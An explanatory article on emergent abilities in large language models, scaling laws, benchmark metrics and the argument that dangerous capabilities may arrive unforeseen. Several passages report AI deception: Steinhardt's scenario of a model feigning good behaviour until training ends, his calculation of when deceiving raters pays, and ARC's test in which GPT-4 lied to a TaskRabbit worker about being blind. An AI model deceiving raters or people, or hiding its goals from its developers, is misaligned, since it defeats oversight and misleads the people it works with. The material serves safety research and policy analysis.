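# Emergent abilities and the argument that dangerous AI capabilities cannot be foreseen

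## Scaling, metrics and the meaning of an emergent ability

In research on artificial intelligence, an emergent ability is one that small language models lack and larger ones have. Wei, Tay and colleagues brought the term into wide use in 2022 with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, which listed examples such as three-digit addition, at which small models fail almost completely. Several researchers inferred that if skill at arithmetic can arrive without warning, so might skill at breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that these abilities seemed to appear abruptly mainly because of how researchers had scored the models' answers. The dispute depends on a few technical terms, which the participants do not always use in the same way.

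### Tokens, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a collection of web pages for training that contained 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word.

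How the network processes a text depends on its parameters, which are numbers that start at random values. A training algorithm adjusts them a little at a time so that the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next. The largest model in the experiments of Kaplan and colleagues had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind many early claims about emergence, had 175 billion.

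Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). As a rule of thumb, a run takes about six operations per parameter per training token. Wei and colleagues put GPT-3's training compute at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which by this rule corresponds to roughly 300 billion tokens.

"Scale" can mean parameters, data or compute. The three usually grow together, but DeepMind's Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters as its predecessor Gopher and used similar compute. Wei and colleagues therefore warn against treating the scale at which an ability first appears as a fixed property of the ability. For example, a smaller model may gain the same ability if it is trained on better data.

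Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a large body of text. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.1, its loss on the token is 2.30. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at a probability of 1 it is zero.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from scale. Kaplan and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and found that the loss followed a power law. For training compute C, with the size of the model well matched to the budget and plenty of data, their formula is

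L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C₀ is a constant that depends on, among other things, how the text is cut into tokens. With their value for C₀, a run of about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP gives a loss of about 2.66. If the trend continues, a run a thousand times larger gives about 1.88. Put as probabilities, the model's typical confidence in the right token goes from 7% to 15%. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 3 or 4%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. The gains are small for the money, but they are regular. On a graph with logarithmic axes the points lie close to a straight line, over many orders of magnitude.

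The loss cannot fall to zero, because no model can predict with certainty what a person will write next. Later versions of the formula therefore add a floor: L = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where L∞ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. Newer fits have also replaced the exact numbers from 2020. Zhao (2026) observes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a scaling law may summarise what happens without fully explaining the cause, so anyone who uses it to predict is assuming that the trend will hold.

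A more serious limitation, for anyone worried about particular abilities, is that the law predicts loss on text in general. It doesn't predict downstream performance, which is a model's score on a particular task, such as addition, chemistry or computer intrusion. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, explain that performance on one task can change abruptly while overall loss changes smoothly, because any one task is a tiny part of everything a model might write. They compare this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than the average for the season.

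### Benchmarks and the rules for scoring them

Researchers mostly measure downstream performance with benchmarks, which are standardised tests on a fixed set of tasks. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including history, law and mathematics. BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers. Testers often put a few solved examples before the question, without training the model any further. This is called few-shot prompting.

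A metric is the rule that turns the model's answers into a score. Three metrics matter most for the dispute about emergence.

| Metric | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if the whole answer is right, 0 otherwise | Asked for 123 + 456, a model that writes 579 scores 1. A model that writes 578 scores 0, the same as one that writes "apple". |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 1 if the model gives its highest probability to the right option, 0 otherwise | The right option gets 0.30 and a wrong one gets 0.35: the score is 0. |
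| Brier score | The squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), added up; lower is better | Probabilities of 0.30 for the right option and 0.35, 0.20 and 0.15 for the wrong ones give 0.49 + 0.12 + 0.04 + 0.02, or about 0.68. |

On a whole benchmark, each of these is an average over the questions. (For questions with two options, Schaeffer and colleagues count only the gap on the right answer, which halves the Brier score and changes nothing else.)

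Suppose a somewhat larger model takes the same multiple-choice question and moves six points of probability from the leading wrong option to the right one, so that the right option has 0.36 and the wrong one 0.29. Accuracy on the question goes from 0 to 1, while the Brier score improves from 0.68 to 0.56. The change in the model is modest, but multiple-choice accuracy, like exact match, is all-or-nothing, so it jumps. The Brier score is continuous and changes in proportion. The 2023 reply to the claims of emergence rests largely on this difference between metrics.

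All-or-nothing metrics are still reasonable, because someone who needs a sum done has little use for an answer with two of its three digits correct. But the choice of metric affects what it means for an ability to be "absent". Absence means a score near 25% on a four-option test, where a model that guesses will get about a quarter of the answers right, and a score near zero on an exact-match test.

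### From Anderson's essay to language models

Wei and colleagues define an emergent ability as one that is "not present in smaller models" but is present in larger ones. They adapted this definition from Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Both they and Steinhardt trace the idea to an essay by the physicist Philip Anderson.

In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) argued against a belief among his colleagues that once physicists know the fundamental laws, the rest of science is a matter of applying them. He accepted that everything obeys those laws, but denied that one could work out the world from them, because "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear". Physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance, about thirty years before anyone explained it.

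One of Anderson's simpler examples concerns molecules. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid of four atoms that turns itself inside out about thirty billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and it inverts at a tenth of the rate. Nobody has observed phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, inverting at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule from a living organism, with about forty atoms, twists in one direction and stays that way. Large molecules thus have a lasting left- or right-handedness that the smallest lack, although nothing in the series changes abruptly. Anderson did hold that matter in very large systems passes through mathematically sharp transitions from one state to another, but he did not require a sharp transition for a property to count as new.

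His idea of unpredictability concerned deriving the behaviour of a whole from the laws of its parts. The later debate is about whether someone who has tested small language models can foresee what a large one will do. That requires only a trend that holds as models grow, not a theory of the parts.

In his 2022 essay *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, Steinhardt uses "emergence" for any change in kind that comes from an increase in quantity, whether sudden or gradual, and reserves "phase transition" for the sudden cases. For example, a chain reaction starts in uranium only above a certain mass, whereas the specialisation of labour develops gradually.

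"Emergent" also has an older, looser sense that has nothing to do with scale. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, distinguishes the two senses in an explainer for policymakers. Engineers specify the structure of the network and the training algorithm, then discover everything the model can do. They don't program in facts, such as that apples grow on trees. In that sense every ability of every neural network is emergent, including those of the smallest. Bommasani and colleagues had something like this in mind in 2021 when they described emergent behaviour as "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed", a definition that Steinhardt (2021), in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, thought a better fit for self-organising systems. The looser sense is true of neural networks almost by definition, so it isn't evidence about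 whether the next model will surprise anyone. An argument that moves from this sense to the claim about scale needs separate evidence for that claim.

Even within the narrower sense, definitions vary. CSET notes that the formal 2022 wording mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the discussion around it relies on both. Read literally, it would cover an ability that grew gradually, like the skills a professional basketball player has developed since the age of five. Later authors have added the missing elements in different combinations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes suddenness in the definition. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports that most of the roughly 100 papers reviewed by Berti and colleagues in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) equate emergence with discontinuous appearance. In the second International AI Safety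 Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) instead define emergent capabilities as ones that arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict "even with full information about the training setup", without mentioning a jump or model size.

Another proposal defines emergence by a model's loss instead of its size. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), call an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This makes it possible to compare a small model that has had a lot of training with a large model that has had less.

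### Sharpness, unforeseeability and unlisted abilities

Behind these definitions lie three claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

Sharpness is the claim that an ability goes from absent to present over a small increase in scale. Unforeseeability is the claim that nobody can predict from smaller models the scale at which the ability will appear. Schaeffer and colleagues treat these two as the defining properties of emergence. The remaining claim concerns unlisted abilities, which a trained model already has but nobody has tested for. Ganguli and colleagues discuss these separately from abrupt change, and say they arise because people can give a language model any input.

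A change can be both sharp and foreseeable. Water at sea level boils at 100 °C, and a cook with a thermometer can tell when it is about to boil because people have boiled water before. Someone who had only heated water from 20 to 80 °C and plotted its temperature would see no sign in the curve that it boils. Uranium is the closer parallel to a language model that nobody has built yet, since physicists can estimate the critical mass from measurements on smaller, safe assemblies. They can do so because they measure the right quantity, neutron multiplication, which rises steadily well before the chain reaction can sustain itself.

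In their 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues write that emergent abilities are absent from smaller models and "thus" cannot be predicted by simply extrapolating performance. This is true if performance means the score on the task, because a flat line at zero extrapolates to zero. Some other measurement of the smaller models might still predict the ability, but experiments would have to show whether one does.

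Even gradual change can be unpredictable. Air temperature changes smoothly from hour to hour, but no forecaster can say what it will be at noon on a given day two months ahead. Similarly, a benchmark score might rise without any jump but at a rate that differs between model families, so that nobody can predict when it will pass the level that matters. A smooth curve plotted after the fact is therefore weak evidence that anyone could have predicted it.

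An ability can also develop gradually and be perfectly predictable in principle, but go unnoticed because it isn't on the list of tests. Similarly, lead in a town's water supply may rise slowly, at a rate any chemist could work out from the state of the pipes, but the residents won't know until somebody tests the water. Three-digit addition, by contrast, was on the list of tests from the beginning, so any surprise it caused was not due to a failure to look.

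Claims about sharpness and unforeseeability concern a series of models of increasing scale. Unlisted abilities concern a single existing model, so they would remain a problem even if scaling stopped. Ganguli and colleagues describe how players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3, found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic. The game had been able to do this since its release. Sometimes testers ask the right question but lack the technique to bring out an ability. Researchers found, for example, that existing models did much better at mathematics when the prompt asked them to think step by step. Using prompts, tools or further training to bring out what a model can do is called elicitation. A test with poor elicitation can miss an ability that the model has.

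The three claims have different consequences for someone responsible for safety. A dangerous ability that appears abruptly but predictably leaves time to prepare, provided that somebody makes the forecast and others believe it. An ability that grows slowly can still cause harm before anyone thinks to measure it, and a better metric for the existing benchmarks will not help, because those benchmarks do not test for it.

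## The argument from sudden abilities to unannounced dangers, 2021 to 2023

The worry that dangerous abilities might appear without warning is slightly older than the term "emergent abilities". Steinhardt described it in 2021, the year before Wei and colleagues published their list of such abilities. By the summer of 2023, researchers at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each presented a version of it, and a large group of policy researchers had given it as the first of three reasons for regulating the most capable models.

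### Fast change and slow institutions

Steinhardt's 2021 commentary was a reply to a Stanford report in which Bommasani and colleagues had identified two trends, emergence and homogenisation. Homogenisation meant that developers were building more and more applications in the same way, often on top of the same few models. Steinhardt agreed about both trends, but thought the Stanford group had failed to conclude that if new abilities keep emerging, AI systems may soon do things that nobody is preparing for. An emergent ability to hack, for instance, could lead to new kinds of misuse "without sufficient time to respond". He also expected deception to emerge, because developers were increasingly training models on human ratings, and a model can sometimes get a good rating by misleading the rater.

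Homogenisation makes this worse by slowing the response, since a developer can't easily replace a model that many products depend on. Governments may be slower still. Steinhardt estimated that a new AI capability took six months to five years to go from its first signs to being everywhere, while institutions often take years or decades to respond to a new technology. Governments took more than a year to develop a full policy response to the coronavirus. Steinhardt wanted people to start thinking a decade ahead.

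A change that takes six months to five years is not sudden. This part of the argument works even for abilities that develop gradually, provided that institutions move more slowly. He relied on other evidence to show that abilities can appear sharply, mainly GPT-3's arithmetic, which appeared over "only a 30x increase in model size".

### Anticipating what trends miss

In January 2022 Steinhardt took up the question of how to forecast AI in a series of posts called *More Is Different for AI*. He was inclined to extend existing trends, but emergence troubled him because it suggested that the trends would keep breaking. In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* he proposed comparing future AI systems with several reference points, which he called anchors. The first is today's systems, but they had already proved a poor guide to emergent abilities. The second is humans, since later machines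 may well do what people can do and machines can't yet. The third is an imagined AI system that optimises perfectly, and the forecaster works out what it would do to reach its goal. The results often look absurd compared with the behaviour of existing systems. Steinhardt counted this in the method's favour, because a third anchor would add little if it always agreed with the other two.

He worked through one such case in *ML systems will have weird failure modes*. Suppose an AI system in training has a goal that differs from the one its developers reward. If it looks only one step ahead, it acts on its own goal and the training corrects it. But if it plans far ahead and has information about its own training, its best strategy is to do what the developers want until training ends and then pursue its own goal. The developers would see good behaviour up to release, so they could not foresee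 the change from any trend in that behaviour.

Steinhardt at first found this story "pretty crazy and implausible", because machine-learning systems were bad at long-term planning and at understanding their surroundings. He came to discount that reaction, since both abilities could emerge with scale. He still had other doubts, because a system that really shared the developers' goal would do equally well in training, and detailed stories about the future are almost always wrong. He also argued that predicting an emergent ability requires a reason to expect that particular ability. He expected planning and awareness of the environment because they are useful for a great many tasks.

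He also did not want thought experiments to replace measurement. *Anchor weights for ML* gave current systems a weight of 4, complex systems (such as brains and ecosystems) 3, thought experiments 2 and humans 0.3. He complained that people who rely on the thought experiment of a perfect optimiser tend to neglect what researchers know about real neural networks, including that their training is "smooth and continuous".

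Steinhardt's model for handling a sharp change was the physicist Enrico Fermi, who built the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago. As Steinhardt tells it, a pile of uranium 56 layers high would have done nothing, while one of 57 layers, left alone, would have killed everyone nearby. Fermi knew where the threshold lay from his theory and continuous measurements, and he had cadmium rods to stop the reaction. AI researchers had no comparable theory or measurements, though Steinhardt thought they could develop both. On this view, research might make sudden changes in AI foreseeable.

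*Emergent deception and emergent optimization* (2023) offers two rules of thumb for predicting some emergent abilities. The first is that an ability is a good candidate for future emergence if existing models lack it and it would lower a model's training loss. Arithmetic meets the second condition because the training text contains sums. The second rule is that a complex method tends to overtake a simple one as models get larger. For example, step-by-step reasoning makes small models less accurate than direct answering, because mistakes in the early steps disrupt the later ones, but it makes large models more accurate.

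He applied the second rule to deception, by which he meant misleading a human supervisor because this earns as much reward as doing the task, or more. Suppose that supervisors rate answers from 1 to 7. A good honest answer gets 6, a deception that nobody notices gets 6.5, and one that the supervisor catches gets 1. If p is the chance of escaping notice, deception pays when

6.5p + 1(1 − p) > 6

which means that p must be greater than 10/11, or about 91%. A model that could get away with it 90% of the time would gain nothing by trying, and at 92% it would gain by trying every time. In practice the chance varies from question to question, so the change would be less abrupt. Even so, the skill may grow steadily while the behaviour stays at zero and then rises fast. The threshold here comes from the rewards used in training, so a different way of scoring the test answers would not remove it.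 A separate test of the skill, however, could give warning.

Steinhardt concluded that emergent risks "can be concretely predicted in at least some cases", a more hopeful position than people often associate with the argument. His rules help identify which abilities to watch for, but not the scale at which any of them will appear.

### From arithmetic to harm

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic added an economic point. Scaling laws make large models a safer investment, because a developer can estimate how much general performance a given sum will buy. Companies therefore have good reason to build these models even though they can't foresee their particular abilities. An investor can do well by knowing the general trend, but someone responsible for safety needs to know when a particular dangerous ability will appear.

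Their examples of abrupt change were addition, general-knowledge exams and short programs. They called these abilities "relatively anodyne" but said that potentially harmful abilities may also emerge at scale and may be difficult to anticipate, and that tests on smaller models would not necessarily reveal them. The whole argument depends on this inference, which is an analogy because none of the three examples was itself dangerous.

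"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" shows what a harmful ability might look like by testing whether language models can predict if a criminal defendant will offend again, a task for which it says they should not be used. The experiment used data on more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and gave the models the same kind of description that an earlier study had given to human volunteers. Nobody had designed the models for this task. The experiment illustrates abilities nobody had listed better than sudden ones, because anyone with access to such a model could have asked it the same questions.

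Wei and colleagues also briefly discussed "emergent risks", more cautiously than later references to their paper might suggest. They wrote that risks matter whether or not they fit the definition of emergence. The existing evidence on scale and harm was mixed. Larger models did better on a test of gender bias about occupations, but on another test bias could increase with scale when the question was ambiguous. Larger models were also more likely to memorise passages from their training data. On a test of whether models repeat human falsehoods, larger GPT-3 models did worse, but the largest version of DeepMind's Gopher did far better than smaller ones on a multiple-choice form of the test. Among risks that might exist only in future models, the paper mentions hidden "backdoors", inadvertent deception and the production of harmful content, but it gives no data on how any of them changes with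 scale.

### The argument after GPT-4

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it had forecast some of the model's scores from much smaller models, but its safety documentation still treated new abilities as something to search for after training. The section on "risky emergent behaviors" in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* begins with the claim that new capabilities often emerge in more powerful models. The company was most concerned about the ability to make and carry out long-term plans and to acquire power and resources. "Emergent" here means little more than new and worrying, because the section does not compare GPT-4 with smaller models on these behaviours.

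OpenAI gave early versions of GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, to find out whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. ARC connected it to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The tasks included a phishing attack on a particular person and setting up a language model on a new server. In one trial, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for small jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

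ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating on its own, but it had not trained the model further for the tasks or tested the version that OpenAI released, which could process more text at once and was better at solving problems. OpenAI accepted that a reliable judgement would need both the further training and tests of the released version. It recommended that other developers design tests "open-ended enough to detect unforeseen risks", and prepare for jumps in ability after release, which happen without any increase in scale when users find better prompts or train the model further.

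The best-known and least detailed statement of the worry is Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March that gathered more than 31,000 signatures. It calls for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, describing this pause as a step back from a race towards "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". The letter does not define the phrase or include scaling curves. Its note on the research behind its claim of profound risks lists twelve works, but not the papers by Wei and colleagues or Ganguli and colleagues. Its main demand puts the burden of proof on developers, who should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the risks are manageable.

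*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) gave the fullest version of the argument. It covers highly capable general models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Its 24 authors came from universities, policy institutes and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. The paper's first reason for regulation is the "unexpected capabilities problem", which is that a model may acquire a dangerous ability that nobody predicted and nobody notices, either during development or after release. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) lists the same problem under the same name.

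Anderljung and colleagues gave several reasons why dangerous capabilities might not be foreseen. They cited curves on which abilities seem to appear suddenly, a phenomenon they noted was "debated". Their other reasons did not depend on suddenness. They pointed out that nobody can test a general model on every task it might be good at, and that a model's abilities grow after release through further training, access to tools such as search engines, and better prompts. One user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made GPT-3 malfunction, years after OpenAI had first deployed it.

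The authors did not think that the models of 2023 could already cause severe harm. Since nobody could reliably predict which model would be the first that could, they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might. They suggested starting with models trained with more than some very large amount of compute, perhaps 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about 300 times the amount used to train GPT-3.

### The argument step by step

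The reasoning common to these documents has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Some abilities appeared in larger models without signs of them in smaller ones.
2. Nobody could say in advance which abilities would appear, or at what scale.
3. Dangerous capabilities are abilities of the same kind.
4. Therefore, a new model could have a dangerous capability before anyone has looked for it.

Premise 2 is a stronger claim than premise 1, since a flat line of scores shows only that one measurement gave no warning. Wei and colleagues give an example that supports premise 2. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the model's architecture or its training objective, and suggested a different design. PaLM, a later and larger Google model, did better than chance without that change, so the developers had misjudged what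 would fix the failure. But one such case doesn't show that prediction is impossible, and Steinhardt's rules of thumb are an attempt to predict better.

The main reason to accept premise 3 is that a model acquires its harmless and harmful abilities through the same training. Finding a flaw in a program to repair it takes much the same skill as finding it to break in. But a serious attack involves more steps than an addition problem, and a model may master some of them well before the rest. The security experts who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI found that it could explain some vulnerabilities in short pieces of code but was poor at building exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. Anyone tracking this ability could therefore observe partial success. A weapon also requires materials and equipment, which a model does not supply. Three-digit addition may therefore be a poor guide to how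 dangerous capabilities emerge.

The conclusion says only "could". It would hold even if the chance were one in a million, so it can't by itself justify a higher estimate of catastrophe. For that, the argument needs a further premise:

5. If a dangerous capability arrives unannounced, protections against it will not be ready.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance that the next model could help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, and suppose that someone would try. With a year's warning, protections fail 10% of the time, so the overall risk is 1%. Without warning, they fail half the time, and the risk rises to 5% even though the model is no more capable. Advance warning matters much less if the developer tightly restricts access to every new model until testers have examined it thoroughly.

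Steinhardt's remarks on slow institutions are evidence for premise 5, as are the other two reasons Anderljung and colleagues gave for regulation. The first is that developers could not reliably prevent misuse of a model after release, because users kept finding prompts that got round the safeguards. The second is that capabilities spread quickly. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a model that was better on many benchmarks. When Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, copies were on public websites within a week. A developer who discovers a dangerous ability after copies are public can't recall the model.

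If nobody knows at what scale an ability will appear, it may also appear later than people fear, and Wei and colleagues allow that some abilities may never emerge. The argument should therefore make people less confident, whether they felt safe because current models fail a test or were sure that the next model would be dangerous.

These documents mostly use the argument to support testing, regulation or a pause, and do not turn it into a probability of catastrophe. In his 2023 post, Steinhardt put the chance at more than 50% that emergent deception and emergent optimisation would both lead to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted, but this is not an estimate of catastrophe. The open letter contains no estimate. Mila, the Montreal research institute founded by Yoshua Bengio, announced his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of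 signatories in open letter*, but signing is not evidence that he had raised his estimate of catastrophe, let alone that he had done so because of emergence.

### If abilities do not appear suddenly

If sharpness is false, and abilities that seemed to jump had been improving gradually all along, then Premise 1 is false as stated, because the smaller models did show signs of those abilities. A weaker version is still true, namely that the people who tested those models did not see the signs.

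Premise 2 loses its main support but could still be true, since gradual progress can be hard to predict. Premise 3 is unaffected, but it is now more reassuring, because if dangerous capabilities resemble other abilities, they should also develop gradually. The conclusion holds regardless, because no one can test for everything and models improve after release.

Premise 5 becomes weaker, but perhaps less than one might expect. An ability that improves gradually with scale can still arrive suddenly in the world, because developers release models in large steps. OpenAI's biggest language model grew from 1.5 billion parameters to 175 billion in little more than a year. An ability that developed smoothly between those two sizes would still have looked like a jump to anyone who saw only the released models. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggested that developers avoid large jumps in capability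 between generations and assess risks before training begins.

Whether abilities appear suddenly or gradually would matter most for interpreting a clean test result. If they appear suddenly, a score of zero on a test of weapons knowledge is little evidence of what the next model can do. If they develop gradually, a lack of progress on a sufficiently sensitive test is some evidence that a slightly larger model will also be safe.

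## Benchmark curves that seemed to show sudden abilities

The first evidence that abilities appear suddenly came from graphs. Researchers plotted the score on a task against the model's size or training compute, with one point per model. If the points stay at the level of guessing over several sizes and then rise well above it, Wei and colleagues call the ability emergent. Such graphs are still in use. *Agentic Large Language Models* reproduced some in October 2026, alongside the objection that the choice of metric creates the jump.

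### Addition, exams and short programs

GPT-3's addition of three-digit numbers is the clearest of the three examples that Ganguli and colleagues chose. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The version with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%.

DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar pattern on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%. All versions below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. The gain was largest in the humanities and social sciences and smallest in science and mathematics.

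The third example is a set of Google models that write short programs. The model with 68 billion parameters solved the problem with 6% of its programs, and the model with 138 billion did so with 13%. The previous hundredfold increase in size had brought only very small gains.

Addition is the strongest example of a sudden ability, because performance rises from almost total failure to a usable level. A rise from 6% to 13% is hardly a change from absent to present, but the two program-writing models are close in size, so the improvement did happen over a small increase in scale.

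### BIG-Bench and the list of 137

BIG-Bench supplied many more curves, because its organisers ran the same tasks on models of several sizes. They also proposed a measure of how abruptly a score rises, which they called breakthroughness. With the models in order of size, it is

B = (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared steps)

where a step is the change in score from one model to the next larger one. (B is negative if the best score belongs to a smaller model than the worst score does.) Suppose six models score 5, 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80. Every step is 15 points, so B is 75/15, or 5. If they score 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 80, the median squared step is 1 and B is 79.

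The measure has weaknesses. If the five small models had scored 1, 3, 1, 3 and 1, B would be about 40, even though the jump at the end would be much the same. The formula also doesn't account for how far apart the models are in size.

Wei and colleagues instead sorted the tasks by eye. Two of them reviewed all 210 and agreed on which were emergent, though they acknowledged that "near-random" is partly a matter of judgement. They listed 67 emergent tasks, 58 on which scores rose smoothly and 45 on which no model did better than guessing. The other 40 fitted none of these groups, in some cases because the scores were too noisy.

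They also found no clear pattern in the kinds of task where performance jumped. Analogies and word meanings had a high share of emergent tasks. Arithmetic had a fairly low share, which surprised them because some of the earliest examples came from arithmetic. Performance improved smoothly on five versions of a simple arithmetic task, jumped on a modified version, and stayed flat on multi-step arithmetic even for the largest model. Knowing the subject of a test would therefore have helped little in predicting the shape of its curve.

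Jason Wei, the first author, later collected the known cases in a blog post, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*. It lists 67 BIG-Bench tasks, 51 MMLU subjects, seven other tasks and 12 techniques for prompting or training. These are not all independent discoveries, because the evidence for 44 of the MMLU subjects is a single comparison between two sizes of DeepMind's Chinchilla. For 92 of the 118 BIG-Bench and MMLU entries, the first model to beat guessing was the largest in its family. Those curves have only one point above the flat part, so they don't show how quickly the ability developed.

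### Techniques that help only large models

The best known of the 12 techniques is chain-of-thought prompting. The tester adds worked solutions to the examples in the prompt, and the model then writes out its own working before it answers. On mathematical word problems, Google's LaMDA models did better with this method than with ordinary prompts only when trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more. Chain-of-thought prompting is therefore emergent by Wei and colleagues' criterion that an emergent technique is useless or harmful below some scale.

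However, there is evidently no single scale at which writing out intermediate steps starts to help. A related method, the scratchpad, trains a model to write these steps instead of prompting it to. It began to help with eight-digit addition at about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute at which prompting began to help. The comparison is rough because the two tasks differ in difficulty.

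Other researchers soon lowered another of these thresholds. A Google team had found that training a model to follow written instructions made it worse at new tasks if it had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and helped only at around 10²³ FLOP. A different group then got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion parameters and a different architecture. Within months, the first result had proved unreliable as a limit on what small models could do.

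### The Word in Context test

Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. "Bank", for instance, might mean the side of a river in one sentence and a lender in the other. There are two possible answers, so random guessing scores about 50%. GPT-3 failed the test, and PaLM later passed it.

GPT-3 did no better than that at any size with one solved example in the prompt. With several, it got about 55% of the development questions right, but this small gain did not seem to come from scale, and it disappeared on the official test.

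GPT-3's developers suspected that its design caused its poor result on the test. GPT-3 reads from left to right, so it processes the first sentence without access to the second, and it learns only by predicting the next token. Some other models learn by restoring removed or altered words, and can use the text on both sides of a gap. The developers suggested training a model of this kind at about GPT-3's size. Their explanation seemed even more plausible when Chinchilla, which also reads from left to right and was trained with about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, failed the test.

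Google's PaLM then passed with the old design. The 62-billion-parameter version used about as much compute as GPT-3. The 540-billion-parameter version used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times as much, and did much better. Both trained on 780 billion tokens, so a larger dataset can't account for the difference.

This is good evidence against reading a flat curve as a permanent limit. GPT-3's developers may still have been partly right, because a model that reads text in both directions might have passed at a smaller size. We can tell little from this case about how suddenly the ability appeared, since Google trained no PaLM model between 62 and 540 billion parameters.

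### Few models and logarithmic axes

Such gaps are common in the early curves. In Wei and colleagues' list of models, the size gap between the two largest in each family varies widely.

| Family | Number of sizes | Two largest (billions of parameters) | Increase in training compute between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 8 | 13 and 175 | 14 times |
| LaMDA | 13 | 69 and 137 | 5 times |
| Gopher | 4 | 7.1 and 280 | 43 times |
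| Chinchilla | 4 | 7.1 and 70 | 66 times |
| PaLM | 3 | 62 and 540 | 9 times |

Gopher's largest version has 39 times as many parameters as the next largest, or a little over five doublings. The smaller version scored about 25% on MMLU and the larger one 60%. The published scores are consistent with either gradual or sudden improvement. The score could have risen evenly, by six or seven points with each doubling, or it could have stayed flat until 200 billion parameters and then risen sharply.

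Some of the tests are also small. The BIG-Bench task on logical arguments, which Wei and colleagues examined closely along with others, has only 32 questions, so one lucky guess raises the score by about three percentage points.

The horizontal axis adds to the impression of a jump because it is usually logarithmic, so equal distances along it represent equal multiples. *There are no “emergent abilities” in LLMs*, a Better Programming blog post, uses invented data to show how a straight line bends sharply upward on such an axis. GPT-3's accuracy on addition comes fairly close to this pattern. Between 13 and 175 billion parameters, the model grew about thirteenfold and its accuracy tenfold. On an ordinary axis, a straight line through those two points would pass through about 3% at 2.7 billion parameters, but GPT-3 scored below 1% at that size. The logarithmic axis therefore accounts for much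 of the bend, but not all of it.

The logarithmic axis is still reasonable, because developers scale up by multiples and loss follows a regular trend only when they plot it on this kind of axis.

### Differences between model families

Even a well-measured threshold in one model family may not apply to another. On a BIG-Bench test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, GPT-3's scores stayed near zero until about 2 × 10²² training FLOP, and LaMDA's until about 10²³.

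The version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which GPT-3, with 175 billion, and LaMDA, with 137 billion, scored close to chance. The tasks included logic puzzles, reading comprehension and naming a film from a row of emoji. This version of PaLM had used slightly less compute than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA. Wei and colleagues suggest that its training data, which had more code and more languages than LaMDA's, may have helped, as may design details such as splitting numbers into single digits. Nobody tested these explanations separately, because that would have meant training several more large models.

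*Why there are no emergent properties in Large Language Models*, a commentary in Communications of the ACM, disputes that there is any meaningful critical size. This is closer to Wei and colleagues' position than the title suggests, since they never claimed that a given ability requires a fixed scale. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) offers the more specific hypothesis that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into a few general skills. Within each family, a few measures of general skill followed compute closely. If the hypothesis is right, a graph that mixes several families combines the effect of scale with differences in efficiency, and a jump between two points may come more from efficiency than from scale.

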